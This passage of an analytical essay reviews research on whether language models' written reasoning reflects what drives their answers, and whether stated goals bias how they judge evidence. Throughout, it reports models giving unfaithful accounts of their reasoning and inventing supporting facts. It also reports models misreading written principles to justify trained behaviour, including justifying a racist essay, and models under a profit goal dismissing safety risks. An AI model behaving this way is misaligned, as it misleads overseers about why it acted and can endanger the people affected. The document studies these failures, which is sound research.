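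A professor's opinion is evidence, though weak, so a model that follows it isn't necessarily making a mistake. But if the model follows the opinion and then writes two paragraphs of physics to support its answer, readers will wrongly think the claim rests on the physics. Similarly, if a developer allows a claim only when documents support it, a model could break that rule without the text showing it.

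### Contradictory answers without a hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalization without adding anything to the prompts to induce it. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and filtered out pairs where the same answer could be right both times. Each of fifteen models answered every question ten times. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and the errors went in the direction the model favoured on similar questions.

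One pair of questions put to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash concerned a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, the model compared the hemispheres and correctly said no. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it argued that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents, and said no again, this time incorrectly. Each argument seems plausible alone, but together they show that the model changed its standard to keep its answer. In other pairs, models changed the facts, giving the same film different release dates depending on which date supported the answer.

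The rates in 2025 ranged from 13.49% of pairs for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The rate was 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never contradicted itself here but mentioned hints only a quarter of the time. These results are compatible because the two figures have different denominators. Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all the pairs, while hint tests count only the answers that a hint changed. A model can be swayed only rarely and still not mention the influence when it is.

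The contradictions might also arise because changing the order of a question changes which facts the model recalls, and the model then reasons honestly from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this less likely because the models leaned the same way across whole groups of questions and their internal activity partly encoded the bias before any reasoning began, though they call this evidence preliminary.

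More reasoning did not always help. When the researchers let Claude 3.7 Sonnet write up to 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024, the rate rose slightly. On some questions that the model had declined to answer for lack of information, it now made up reasons for a yes or a no. This matters more than the contradictions to a developer who relies on an evidence condition, because the extra reasoning replaced correct abstentions with claims based on invented support.

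### Altering the written steps

Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, or reworded it, and checked whether the final answer changed. If a model gives the same answer with its reasoning deleted, the reasoning can't have had much influence on that answer.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue from there. They might change a 2 to a 7 in a sum, or insert a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. The table gives the results for Google's Gemma 2 9B, based on 21,238 continuations.

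| Questions | Accuracy without interference | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more its answer depended on what it had written. The alterations differed partly between the three sets, so Jia and Mu also made the same kind of numerical change in a harder arithmetic task, where it led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% in school mathematics. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. A small DeepSeek model trained to reason followed the altered steps less often overall.

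Du, Hoyle and colleagues reached a compatible result in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) without altering the model's reasoning. They restarted the reasoning 50 times from each step and recorded how often it ended at the same answer. On hard competition mathematics, nearly every response contained at least one step that clearly changed the odds of reaching that answer. Fewer responses to easier problems contained such a step. These steps are hard to spot by reading. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect, but the second raised the probability of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

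The model's ability limits this pattern. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave two small Qwen models invented facts to link in chains of two to six steps. They replaced the internal activity at the point where the model stated a step with activity from a run in which that step had a different result, rather than editing the text. They counted a success only if the final answer changed to the one the substituted step implied. For the larger model, with 4 billion parameters, this happened 76.9% of the time, and the length of the chain made little difference. For the smaller model, the rate fell from 68% on two-step chains to 30% on six-step chains, so on the longer chains it was largely writing steps that it did not use.

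Editing the text of the same steps changed the larger model's answer 88.2% of the time. Some of those changes may have occurred because the edited transcript no longer made sense, so text-editing experiments probably overstate how much the stated steps matter. The gap was widest on the shortest chains.

None of these experiments used contested claims. But many contested questions are easy for a model in that they appear thousands of times in its training data, so it can produce an answer without working it out. If the pattern carries over, a model's reasoning about whether the left or the right is more violent may affect its answer less than its reasoning about a difficult sum does.

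A model can, however, be right to ignore a step in its written reasoning. When Jia and Mu changed a 3 to a 7 in the reasoning, the model kept using the 3 from the original question, so it relied on the evidence and disregarded a false statement.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers. If a probe can predict the final answer from the activations just before the model starts to reason, the model had probably partly settled on that answer by then.

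Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried this on five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The probes scored at least 0.98 on whether a sentence contained an anachronism and on whether some social behaviour was acceptable. They scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped the models most. Like the step-altering experiments, this suggests that the models work out an answer in their written reasoning when they can't get it otherwise.

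Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model was writing. Answers often flipped, and the reasoning changed to fit the new answer. In one case, a model had correctly judged a sentence about sport to be implausible. After the intervention, it called the same sentence plausible and justified this by falsely stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

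In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes on three small open models to predict whether a hint would change the answer, using only replies whose reasoning didn't mention the hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes reached an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82, which is well above chance but too low to rely on for any single reply. On the narrower task of separating answers that the hint had changed from answers that would have matched the hint anyway, the early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the full reasoning. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

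In one test with Qwen3 8B, a probe recovered the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing in the middle, then rose to 95% by the end. The model apparently returned to the hint as it approached its answer, though the text never mentioned the hint.

The researchers already knew what the hint was and trained these probes on thousands of labelled examples of it, all of them multiple-choice questions. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied explanations for more varied behaviour and found that interpretability tools added nothing to what the transcript alone revealed about Qwen3 8B. A developer who doesn't know which influence to look for may therefore learn little from examining the model's internals.

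An early answer also doesn't prove the model ignored the evidence. A model processes the entire prompt, including any documents in it, before it writes anything. If it has read a report of a trial that found no effect, and a probe then finds "no effect" in its activations, that answer may well have come from the report. The reasoning that follows would be post-hoc, but the answer would still depend on the evidence.

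### Swapping the law while the facts stay the same

Courts have to say which law a decision rests on, so legal questions are a natural place to check whether a cited authority has any influence on a model's answer. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model to reason step by step and name the statute, precedent or clause it relied on. Then they changed the authority and kept the facts the same.

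The study used four sets of cases. In one, the model decides whether a state violated a given article of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), and in another, whether an opinion of the US Supreme Court (SCOTUS) belongs to a given area of law. In CaseHOLD, the model reads an excerpt from a US decision and chooses which of five legal holdings fills the gap in the text. In ContractNLI, it decides whether a confidentiality agreement contains a particular obligation.

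If prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent, for example, the researchers would ask whether this violated Article 8, which protects private life, and then whether it violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should find a violation of Article 8 only. For CaseHOLD they made a much smaller change, replacing only the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe".

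The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. Their verdicts changed much less regularly.

| Cases | What the researchers swapped | Verdicts that changed | Where the correct verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseHOLD | Name of the precedent | 0–21.7% | Not tested |
| ECHR | Article of the Convention | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
| SCOTUS | Area of law | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
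| ContractNLI | Contract obligation | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |

(The ranges run from the lowest model to the highest. The last column covers five models on the two sets of court cases and six on the contracts.)

The models named an authority so often because the prompt contained it and told them to name one, which they typically did in their opening sentence. The experiment shows that a developer who demands a source in the system prompt will usually get one, whether or not the source influenced the answer. It can't show how often a model would cite the right law without being told to.

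The verdict changes are harder to interpret, because an unchanged verdict can be correct. If the facts violate neither article, "no violation" is the right answer both times. The CaseHOLD result is even weaker evidence of unfaithfulness. Without the name, the excerpt still contains the facts and the court's discussion, so the same holding is still correct. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the citation may have been redundant.

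To deal with this, they drew a sample restricted to cases where the correct verdict differs between the two authorities, so a model that answers both questions correctly must change its verdict. If correct unchanged verdicts had been the main reason for the low rates, the rates should have risen sharply in this sample. The rates rose for all six models on the contracts, but for only three of the five models on each set of court cases.

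The restricted sample doesn't remove plain error, however. In these cases the verdict stays the same whenever the model gets exactly one of the two questions wrong. If a model answers each question correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, its verdict changes with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Llama 3.1 8B was right on 69% of the original human-rights cases, which gives an expected rate of verdict changes of 0.69² + 0.31² = 0.57. Its verdict changed in 53.3% of the restricted cases, so ordinary mistakes could account for nearly all of the shortfall from 100%. Qwen3 8B was right on 88.9%, which gives an expected rate of about 0.80, but its verdict changed in only 48.1%. That looks much more like a model that gives the same verdict whichever article it is asked about. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figures come from a different sample. A rate near 50% is also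 hard to interpret, since a model that guessed at random would change its verdict half the time. The share of cases in which a model got both verdicts right would have been more informative.

Sadhu and colleagues usually had 30 cases per model, so a single case moves a rate by more than three percentage points. On the original human-rights cases, the rates were 33.3% for Qwen3 8B (95% interval 14.8% to 51.9%) and 58.6% for Llama 3.1 8B (41.4% to 75.9%). The researchers made 30 pairwise comparisons among six models across the sets of court cases, and only one difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even Qwen3 8B's rate of zero on CaseHOLD rests on 18 usable cases, and a model with a true rate of 15% would produce that result about one time in twenty. Samples of this size can support the finding that verdicts often fail to follow the authority, but not a ranking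 of the models.

The authority did have some effect. Rewording the human-rights question without changing its meaning changed the verdict in 13.8% to 23.3% of cases, less often than changing the article did. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the highest rate of all on the Supreme Court cases, 76.7%, but only 40.0% on the human-rights cases. Nobody has published the same experiment on the leading commercial models, which may do much better.

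### Whether unfaithful reasoning makes the condition empty

These findings suggest an argument that an evidence condition is worthless when the model itself applies it:

1. The condition constrains a model only if the model makes a claim because the evidence supports it.
2. Outsiders find out why a model made a claim by reading its reasoning.
3. Written reasoning often omits or misstates what produced the answer.
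4. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the evidence was the reason.
5. So the condition is empty, because a model can say what it would have said anyway and write the support afterwards.

Someone might reject the first premise because evidence can be excellent even when the person looking for it has already chosen a conclusion, as a barrister has. If a chatbot links to three good studies that establish its claim, a reader who checks them doesn't need to know how the chatbot arrived at it. But Wack and Warren found that fewer than a third of Grok's fact-checking answers named a source or gave a link. A reader who can't check the evidence is trusting that the model would have answered differently if the evidence had been different.

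The third premise is true of some models on some tasks. The experiments do not establish a general rate, and the figures depend heavily on what the researchers counted.

The main objection is that the last step doesn't follow. Premises 3 and 4 concern what a model's text reveals about its decision, but the conclusion concerns the decision itself. A model may respond to evidence without being able to describe how it does so. Haiku gave a false account of its addition, but if the 59 in the question had been a 69, that account wouldn't have stopped it from correctly giving an answer ten higher. The same is often true of people. An experienced radiologist may spot a tumour at a glance and then give textbook reasons that had little to do with what she noticed. Her diagnosis still depends on the scan, because she would have said something different about a healthy lung.

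The objection shows that a model with unfaithful reasoning could be following the evidence, but it gives no reason to think that any particular model is. In the hint experiments, models changed their answers because of a suggestion and gave a different explanation in their reasoning. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, the model invented a fact about Messi when the researchers pushed it towards a conclusion. An unfaithful account also does some harm even when the claim depends on good evidence, because an editor who requires two documents for an accusation needs to know what evidence the accusation is based on.

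The second premise is the easiest to reject. We find out whether the radiologist uses the scan by showing her a different one and checking whether her report changes, rather than by studying the report she already wrote.

### Changing the evidence and watching the claim

A researcher can do the same with a model by inventing a drug, so that nothing about it appears in the training data, and writing three versions of a trial report with the same journal, length and tone. In one the drug works, in another it doesn't, and in the third the trial ended too early to say. The researcher asks the model many times, with each version, whether the drug works. If the model says it does in 95% of runs with the favourable report and 5% with each of the others, its claim depends on the evidence, even if its explanations are poor. If the figures are 95%, 90% and 92%, the evidence has almost no effect on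 the claim, however thoughtfully the model discusses the trial.

This test is more direct than the others because it measures what the condition requires. A hint test shows whether a model reports an influence researchers planted. Altering the written steps shows whether the answer depends on them, and a probe shows roughly when the answer formed. A model could do badly on all three and still make only claims that its evidence supports.

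The legal experiment came close to this design, and its difficulties suggest some precautions. The correct answer has to differ between versions, because otherwise an unchanged claim is uninformative. The researcher should count how often the model is right on all the versions, not just how often its answer changes. The researcher should also include a version that rewords the same findings, to measure how much the answer varies with wording alone.

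Real topics are harder to test than invented ones. If a model reads one fabricated study claiming that vaccines cause autism and still says they don't, it is behaving well, because the study is a small part of the evidence it has. To test such a claim fairly, the researcher would have to change most of what the model knows about it. When a model makes a claim from memory, there is no document to edit. Zaman and Srivastava used the nearest equivalent, which is to adjust a model's parameters until it has unlearned a particular reasoning step and then check whether the answer changes. This requires access to the parameters, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outsiders for their leading models.

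Anyone who can prompt a model can run the test when the evidence is in the prompt. To test the accusation in Grok's Hollywood reply, a researcher could give a model a list of studio executives and an invented study of film content. The study would find the alleged influence in half the runs and no influence in the other half. If the accusation appeared equally often in both halves, the model would not be basing it on the study, regardless of what it wrote about the findings in its chain of thought.

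## Whether a wanted conclusion bends the judgement of evidence

Two managers read the results of a sales trial, one hoping it succeeded and the other hoping it failed. Different enough figures would change either manager's mind, which would show that both use the evidence, but not whether the one hoping for success needs less of it to conclude that the trial succeeded. To test that, a researcher has to keep the evidence the same and change which conclusion is welcome. Psychologists have done this with people for decades, and researchers have recently begun doing it with language models.

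### Motivated reasoning in people

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one has an incentive to reach. Researchers who study it in people and in models still start from Kunda's account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She distinguished the goal of reaching an accurate answer, whatever it is, from a directional goal, the wish to reach a particular answer.

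According to Kunda, people with a directional goal look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they find one. The bias enters during the search. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university may remember more of her past successes than her failures, and work out a theory of why her personality suits academic life. She doesn't notice that she could have built the opposite case from her own memory. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity". An evidence condition gives little protection against it, because the student would sincerely say she had met the condition.

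People tend to ask "Can I believe this?" of a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" of one they dislike. It is easy to answer yes to the first question, because nearly every claim has something in its favour, and no to the second, because nearly all evidence has some flaw. Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this tendency in 44 Cornell University students in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002).

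Each student filled in a questionnaire about how strong and changeable her emotions were, and learned whether she counted as high or low in emotionality. She then read about a supposed study of monks and rabbis. Half the students had to test the hypothesis that all the men in it with low emotionality had died early, and the other half tested the same hypothesis about high emotionality. Each student saw four cards, each representing one of the men, with his emotionality on one side and his age at death on the other. The visible sides read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death", and she had to choose the two cards that would test the hypothesis.

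If the hypothesis is that low emotionality goes with early death, the right cards are "low" and "late death", because only a man with low emotionality who died late could disprove it. People usually overlook the "late death" card. When the hypothesis implied an early death for the student herself, 11 of 24 students (46%) chose correctly, compared with 2 of 20 (10%) when it implied an early death only for people of the other type.

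The threatened students reasoned better, so the bias lies in the difference between the two groups, not in how the threatened students treated the unwelcome claim. A chatbot could have the same fault. If it checks unwelcome claims rigorously but accepts welcome ones without the same scrutiny, every refusal will look like good practice, and a reader will notice the problem only by comparing refusals with approvals.

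Kunda describes critics in the 1970s who argued that people's prior beliefs could explain all these results without any role for wishes. A healthy student already has some reason to doubt that her temperament will kill her. Other experiments found that people solve the card puzzle more often when they suspect the rule is false.

*The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) raises the same problem for research on climate opinion. One reader may reject a scientific report because it contradicts what she wants to go on believing, while another rejects it because she has never trusted the scientists who wrote it. Their survey answers would look identical. Druckman and McGrath conclude that most of the evidence can't distinguish motivated reasoning from honest differences over which sources are credible. They do not conclude that motivated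 reasoning is rare. The distinction matters in practice because a report from a trusted source might persuade the distrustful reader but not the motivated one.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of a wanted conclusion from that of prior belief. Suppose a woman's median estimate of a crime figure is 500, so she thinks the true number is equally likely to be above or below that. A source then tells her that it is above 500, and she has to judge whether the source is truthful. Because she considered both answers equally likely, the message gives her no evidence about the source. If she trusts the source more when its message suits her politics, her prior belief about the number can't be the reason. Thaler found this pattern on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. People are also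 likely to call claims on these subjects politically incorrect.

### What it means for a model to want a conclusion

Kunda counted any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning as a motive, and left open how the mind represents motives. The same approach works for language models. Here, a model "wants" a conclusion if something other than the evidence pushes it towards that conclusion. Training can do this by rewarding one kind of answer, and a developer can do it by writing a goal into the system prompt or assigning the model a persona, such as a committed partisan. xAI's July line, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, was a written goal. It pushed Grok in one direction, and the words "well substantiated" were supposed to limit how far Grok went.

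Models are in one respect easier to study than people, because a researcher can give the same model the same document twice, once with a goal in the prompt and once without. The model's prior beliefs are the same both times, so they can't explain a consistent difference in how it judges the document. This comparison works for goals and personas written in the prompt, but less well for trained tendencies, because training may also change what the model treats as true.

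Prior beliefs affect written reasoning. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, recorded which answer each of three small open models favoured, and how strongly, before it wrote any reasoning. They looked most closely at Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When it strongly favoured an answer, it wrote shorter reasoning that mostly defended that answer and gave fewer reasons against the alternatives. It also tended to keep its first answer, right or wrong. Reasoning lowered its score on these questions from 71.1% to 69.0% but raised its score on a set of mathematics questions from 21.7% to 34.3%.

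Nobody had given Mistral-7B a reason to prefer any of the answers, yet its one-sided reasoning looks just like motivated reasoning. One-sided reasoning therefore does not by itself show that a goal has biased a model's judgement. To show that, a researcher has to introduce the goal and compare the model's judgements with and without it.

### Training against a written rule

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, introduced the goal through training. They used copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and rewarded each for consistently giving one kind of answer. They trained one copy to recommend immediate rewards over larger later ones, and another to do the reverse. They trained a third to recommend safe options over gambles, a fourth to do the reverse, and a fifth to comply with harmful requests. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and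 training pushed it towards the highest-scoring answer and away from the lowest. Most copies reached the maximum score within ten rounds.

Howe and Carroll then gave each copy a set of written principles that required the opposite behaviour. For instance, a copy trained to take the immediate reward had principles in its system prompt that favoured long-term benefit. The more training a copy had received, the less often it followed them. It discussed the principles and concluded that they supported what training had taught it to do, and it seldom rejected them openly.

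In one trace, the model took the immediate reward and dismissed a principle about creating value with the remark "I may not even need it in a year". It also misread a principle about being helpful as a reason to choose the immediate reward. Another copy of the model justified writing a racist essay by arguing that it would make people angry, which would raise awareness and help combat racism.

Prior belief is a poor explanation for these results, because copies of the same model, trained in opposite directions on the same questions, produced arguments for opposite conclusions. Training may have changed which option each copy treated as better, but that is no reason to misread a rule that plainly requires the other option.

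The design made rationalization easier. In the four settings about choices, Howe and Carroll asked the model to say which answer it thought was correct before it went through the principles, which encourages it to defend that answer. When they simply told the model to follow the principles, it obeyed more often, but in most settings its obedience still fell during training.

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. The remark about not needing the reward in a year may be an accurate record of how the model reached its choice. If so, neither a hint test nor an activation probe would find a hidden cause, because the bad argument is written in the reasoning, and a reader has to recognize that it's bad.

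The two researchers had another model, Google's small and cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, read the principles, the question and the reasoning, and score each case from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers independently scored 50 cases. The two sets of scores matched exactly in 27 cases and came within one point in 46. When the researchers gave the same job to an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B, they disagreed with a large share of its verdicts.

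Howe and Carroll also tested whether motivated reasoning could change the verdict of a model that checks for broken rules. The untrained Llama first saw only the principles and the final answer, then saw them again with the reasoning added. In some cases it correctly reported a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. These cases became more common during training in all five settings.

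Part of that growth arose because Howe and Carroll counted cases, and the trained models broke their principles more often as training went on. The count would probably have risen even if the arguments had become no more persuasive. It also leaves out any violations that the checker caught only because it had read the reasoning. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did the checking, the reasoning misled it in at most 2 of 60 cases at any stage of training. Those cases included the trace about not needing the reward in a year, which Gemini scored as fully genuine.

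These experiments test whether models obey rules for making choices, not how they weigh facts. They are still relevant to a requirement that claims be "well substantiated", because that is also a rule in a prompt, and it is vaguer than most of Howe and Carroll's principles. A model that can interpret a requirement for long-term benefit as permission to take the money now could also interpret weak evidence as substantiation.

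Howe and Carroll's experiments don't show how often this happens in commercial products. They ran each experiment once, on one small model, and all of the model's extra training conflicted with the later rules. They doubt that a leading company would train a model that way. Musk did ask X users for "politically incorrect" statements to use in training Grok, but nobody outside xAI knows how much of that material the company used.

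### A profit goal and ambiguous safety reports

Eric So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, put the goal in the prompt and gave the models evidence to judge. Eight models, each from a different company, played an assistant that reports to the finance chief and board of an invented maker of cleaning products. Each run presented one of three documents:

- **Accidents.** Recorded workplace incidents rose from 1 to 2 to 4 over three quarters. The safety coordinator notes that four is still below the five that trigger a report to the board.
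- **Near misses.** The third shift worked 20% of the hours but had 7 of the 12 near misses. The plant's safety manager credits a strong habit of reporting on that shift.
- **Eye irritation.** A cleaner's average test score falls exactly on the line for a warning label. The regulatory manager prefers the median, which is slightly below it.

In every document, someone inside the company offers a plausible reason not to worry. Some runs used a prompt with no stated goal. Others used a prompt in which the assistant's "primary objective" was to maximise profitability, and it would be judged both on not escalating routine matters and on not missing material risks. A third version of the prompt also listed the costs of each kind of mistake. Each combination of model, document and prompt was run 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials.

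A panel of three models scored each response. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also among the eight being tested. The profit goal raised by 6.8 percentage points the share of responses that accepted the reassuring explanation and dismissed the risk, and the version that listed the costs raised it by 5.4 points. The share that advised alerting the board changed more, falling from 74.4% to 60.5%.

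| Share of responses | No goal | Profit goal |
|---|---|---|
| Advised alerting the board | 74.4% | 60.5% |
| Used profit as a reason to dismiss the risk | 24.2% | 36.1% |
| Used profit as a reason to report the risk | 56.0% | 46.1% |
| Acknowledged the risk, dismissed it on financial grounds and let it pass | 6.4% | 11.9% |

More than 99% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the risk, with or without the goal. Even without the goal, many texts discussed money, usually to argue that an investigation would cost less than a lawsuit. The goal made that argument rarer and the opposite one more common. Hiding the reasoning from the scoring models left the effect almost unchanged, at 6.7 points, which suggests that they were responding to the verdict itself and not to the talk of profit.

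The models differed widely around this average. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed risks 20.7 points more often under the profit goal, and xAI's Grok 3 Mini more than 15 points more often. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B) barely changed, which shows that the goal does not always have a large effect, though nobody has established why. With only eight models that vary this much, it is hard to predict how another would behave. In the analysis that made the most allowance for these differences, the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.97 to 4.57, which just includes 1, or no effect. In a follow-up with only ten runs per combination, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned at its highest effort setting.

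A larger follow-up with four models tested other goals and removed the sentence about escalating routine matters. The plain profit goal raised dismissals by 8.3 points. "Sound business judgment" raised them by 7.2 points, although a manager with sound judgement might well report more risks. Efficiency and growth each raised them by 9.7 points. A combined profit and safety goal raised them by 6.4 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a safety goal alone barely changed them (0.6 points).

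The paper attributes the effect to the direction of the goal. The result for "sound business judgment" suggests, more broadly, that any phrase that makes the model write like a manager also makes it more willing to accept a colleague's reassurance. Either way, a developer can't assume that a harmless-looking phrase in a system prompt won't change the model's verdicts.

One objection is that the models only did what the company told them to do. The paper replies that the profit paragraph warned against missing real risks, and that obedient models should have been more cautious when the goal was safety, which these were not. The second point is weak, because a model with no stated goal may already treat safety as its main concern. But obedience wouldn't make the verdicts reliable. If a verdict that nothing needs the board's attention would have been different without the profit goal, it depends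 on the prompt as well as on the factory.

The three documents also have no agreed right answer. The researchers chose them so that a competent reviewer could go either way. When the danger was obvious, every model alerted the board whatever its goal. Researchers can still test whether the goal affects the verdict, since the same document should get the same verdict with or without it, but they can't say that the profit-minded verdicts were worse. For example, a reviewer who left the four accidents off the board's agenda would have been applying the coordinator's threshold of five.

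### Moving the standard or misreading the evidence

A goal can change a verdict by changing either the threshold for asserting a claim or the reading of the evidence. Suppose a model rates the support for a claim from 0 to 100 and asserts the claim only at 70 or above. If a goal lowers the threshold to 55, the model will assert a claim it rates 60, although it reads the evidence exactly as before. If the goal instead raises the rating from 60 to 75, the model will assert the claim although the threshold is still 70. A user sees the same assertion in both cases. Someone who asks "Can I believe this?" has lowered the threshold, while Kunda's student, who remembers mostly her successes, has misread the evidence.

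Developers can keep the standard of evidence fixed by writing it down, for example by requiring two independent studies. They would need a different remedy if the model misreads the evidence, because it would then report that two weak studies meet the requirement.

Changing how much evidence is required before acting can also be legitimate. Board meetings cost money, and a struggling company may reasonably want stronger signs of trouble before it calls one. But the danger to a worker on the third shift doesn't depend on the company's goals, so a model that rates the danger lower because of a profit goal is making a mistake.

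The paper presents its severity ratings as evidence that a wanted conclusion bends a model's judgement. Each model rated its findings as high, medium or low in severity, and the ratings were lower with a profit goal. Only 0.3% of ratings were "low" without a goal, and that share rose with one. The paper argues that the ratings would have stayed the same if the goal had only raised the threshold for acting, and concludes that the goal changes what models perceive.

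That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. As the paper acknowledges, the form didn't specify whether severity meant harm to people or harm to the business, so an assistant told to maximise profit might reasonably rate the financial harm. A model could also estimate the danger as before but change how much danger it requires to choose "medium" over "low".

Because of the problem with the form, the paper gives most weight to the models' advice about alerting the board, which doesn't depend on a definition of severity. But that advice is a decision to act, and the models would recommend alerting the board less often whether they had misread the danger or set a higher threshold for reporting it. The severity ratings make misreading plausible, but they don't rule out a changed standard.

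A better question would mean the same thing under any goal. After showing the model the near-miss document, a researcher could ask how likely someone on the third shift is to be injured in the next quarter, or how likely it is that better reporting explains the extra near misses. If the profit goal changed those probabilities, it would have changed how the model judged the evidence. If the probabilities stayed the same but the model became less likely to advise alerting the board, the goal would have changed how much evidence the model required before giving that advice.

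### Assigned personas and copies of human experiments

Giving a model a persona can make it reason worse, even on questions that have nothing to do with the persona. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports that a model told to answer as a physically disabled person scored 33% lower on average than the same model told to answer as an able-bodied person. The drop appeared to come from stereotypes about what disabled people can do, as the model made false assumptions about them on 96% of the sets of questions. The persona gave the model no reason to favour a wrong answer, so this is not motivated reasoning, and the models of 2023 are long out of date.

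Giving a model a political persona comes closer to giving it a wanted conclusion. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments from 2025 in which personas changed models' behaviour in ways that resembled human motivated reasoning. Saloni Dash and colleagues assigned models traits such as political affiliation and gender. Eunjung Cho and colleagues assigned an occupation and a goal to models that summarised legal material.

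It is debatable whether this counts as bias. A model told to be a fierce partisan may judge evidence badly because it is imitating how it expects a fierce partisan to judge. One of the old instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's posts of July 2025 told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, which describes a character as much as it sets a goal. Whether the model is biased or playing a role hardly matters for a public chatbot, because users receive the partisan's verdict either way.

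Pate and colleagues tested ten models without a persona, giving them the texts and questions from four American studies of political motivated reasoning, which had 8,558 human participants in total. One study asked for opinions on a 2007 energy law. Some participants learned in advance that they would have to justify their party affiliation, which made them agree more with their party. Others learned that they would have to justify their opinion, which was meant to encourage accuracy. The other studies varied factors such as how far apart the parties stood on an issue, or whether a message politicised the science of fracking.

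The models didn't react as people had. For each study, Pate and colleagues ranked the versions of the text by their effect on people and by their effect on each model, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they match and 0 when they are unrelated. The highest correlation for any model in any study was 0.53, for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on the energy law. The same model scored −0.26 on a study of oil drilling and immigration. Asking some of the models to explain their answers changed their behaviour but didn't make them react as people had. Neither did giving some of them the demographic profiles of the original participants in the fracking study, so a persona doesn't always produce the human pattern.

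This doesn't show that models are free of motivated reasoning. A person asked to justify her party affiliation feels some loyalty to the party, but a model without a persona may have no such loyalty for the request to trigger. The profit paragraph, by contrast, gave the models an explicit goal. A model could be unaffected by the cues that sway voters and still be influenced by a goal stated in its system prompt.

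The cues also affected whether some models answered, which the correlations don't measure. Models often gave no opinion, and only three of the ten answered often enough to be compared with people in all four studies. In the energy study, three models failed to answer more or less often depending on whether the text asked them to justify a party affiliation, justify an opinion or do neither. Dropping the versions with too many missing answers was reasonable, but it means the comparison mainly covers the models and questions least sensitive to the subject.

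The models' opinions also followed their ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did. In the two studies that asked for ratings of the arguments on each side, people's support for a policy closely followed how much stronger they found the arguments in its favour, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. For the models, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in one study and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the other. An evidence condition requires opinions to follow judgements of the arguments closely, whether or not anyone wants a particular answer.

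### How many unsupported claims a bent judge lets through

None of these studies tested the July instruction that permitted Grok to be politically incorrect, so its effect, if any, on Grok's standard of evidence remains unmeasured. Grok 3 Mini was among the models whose judgements shifted most under the profit goal, but it was judging factory documents and had not been given that permission.

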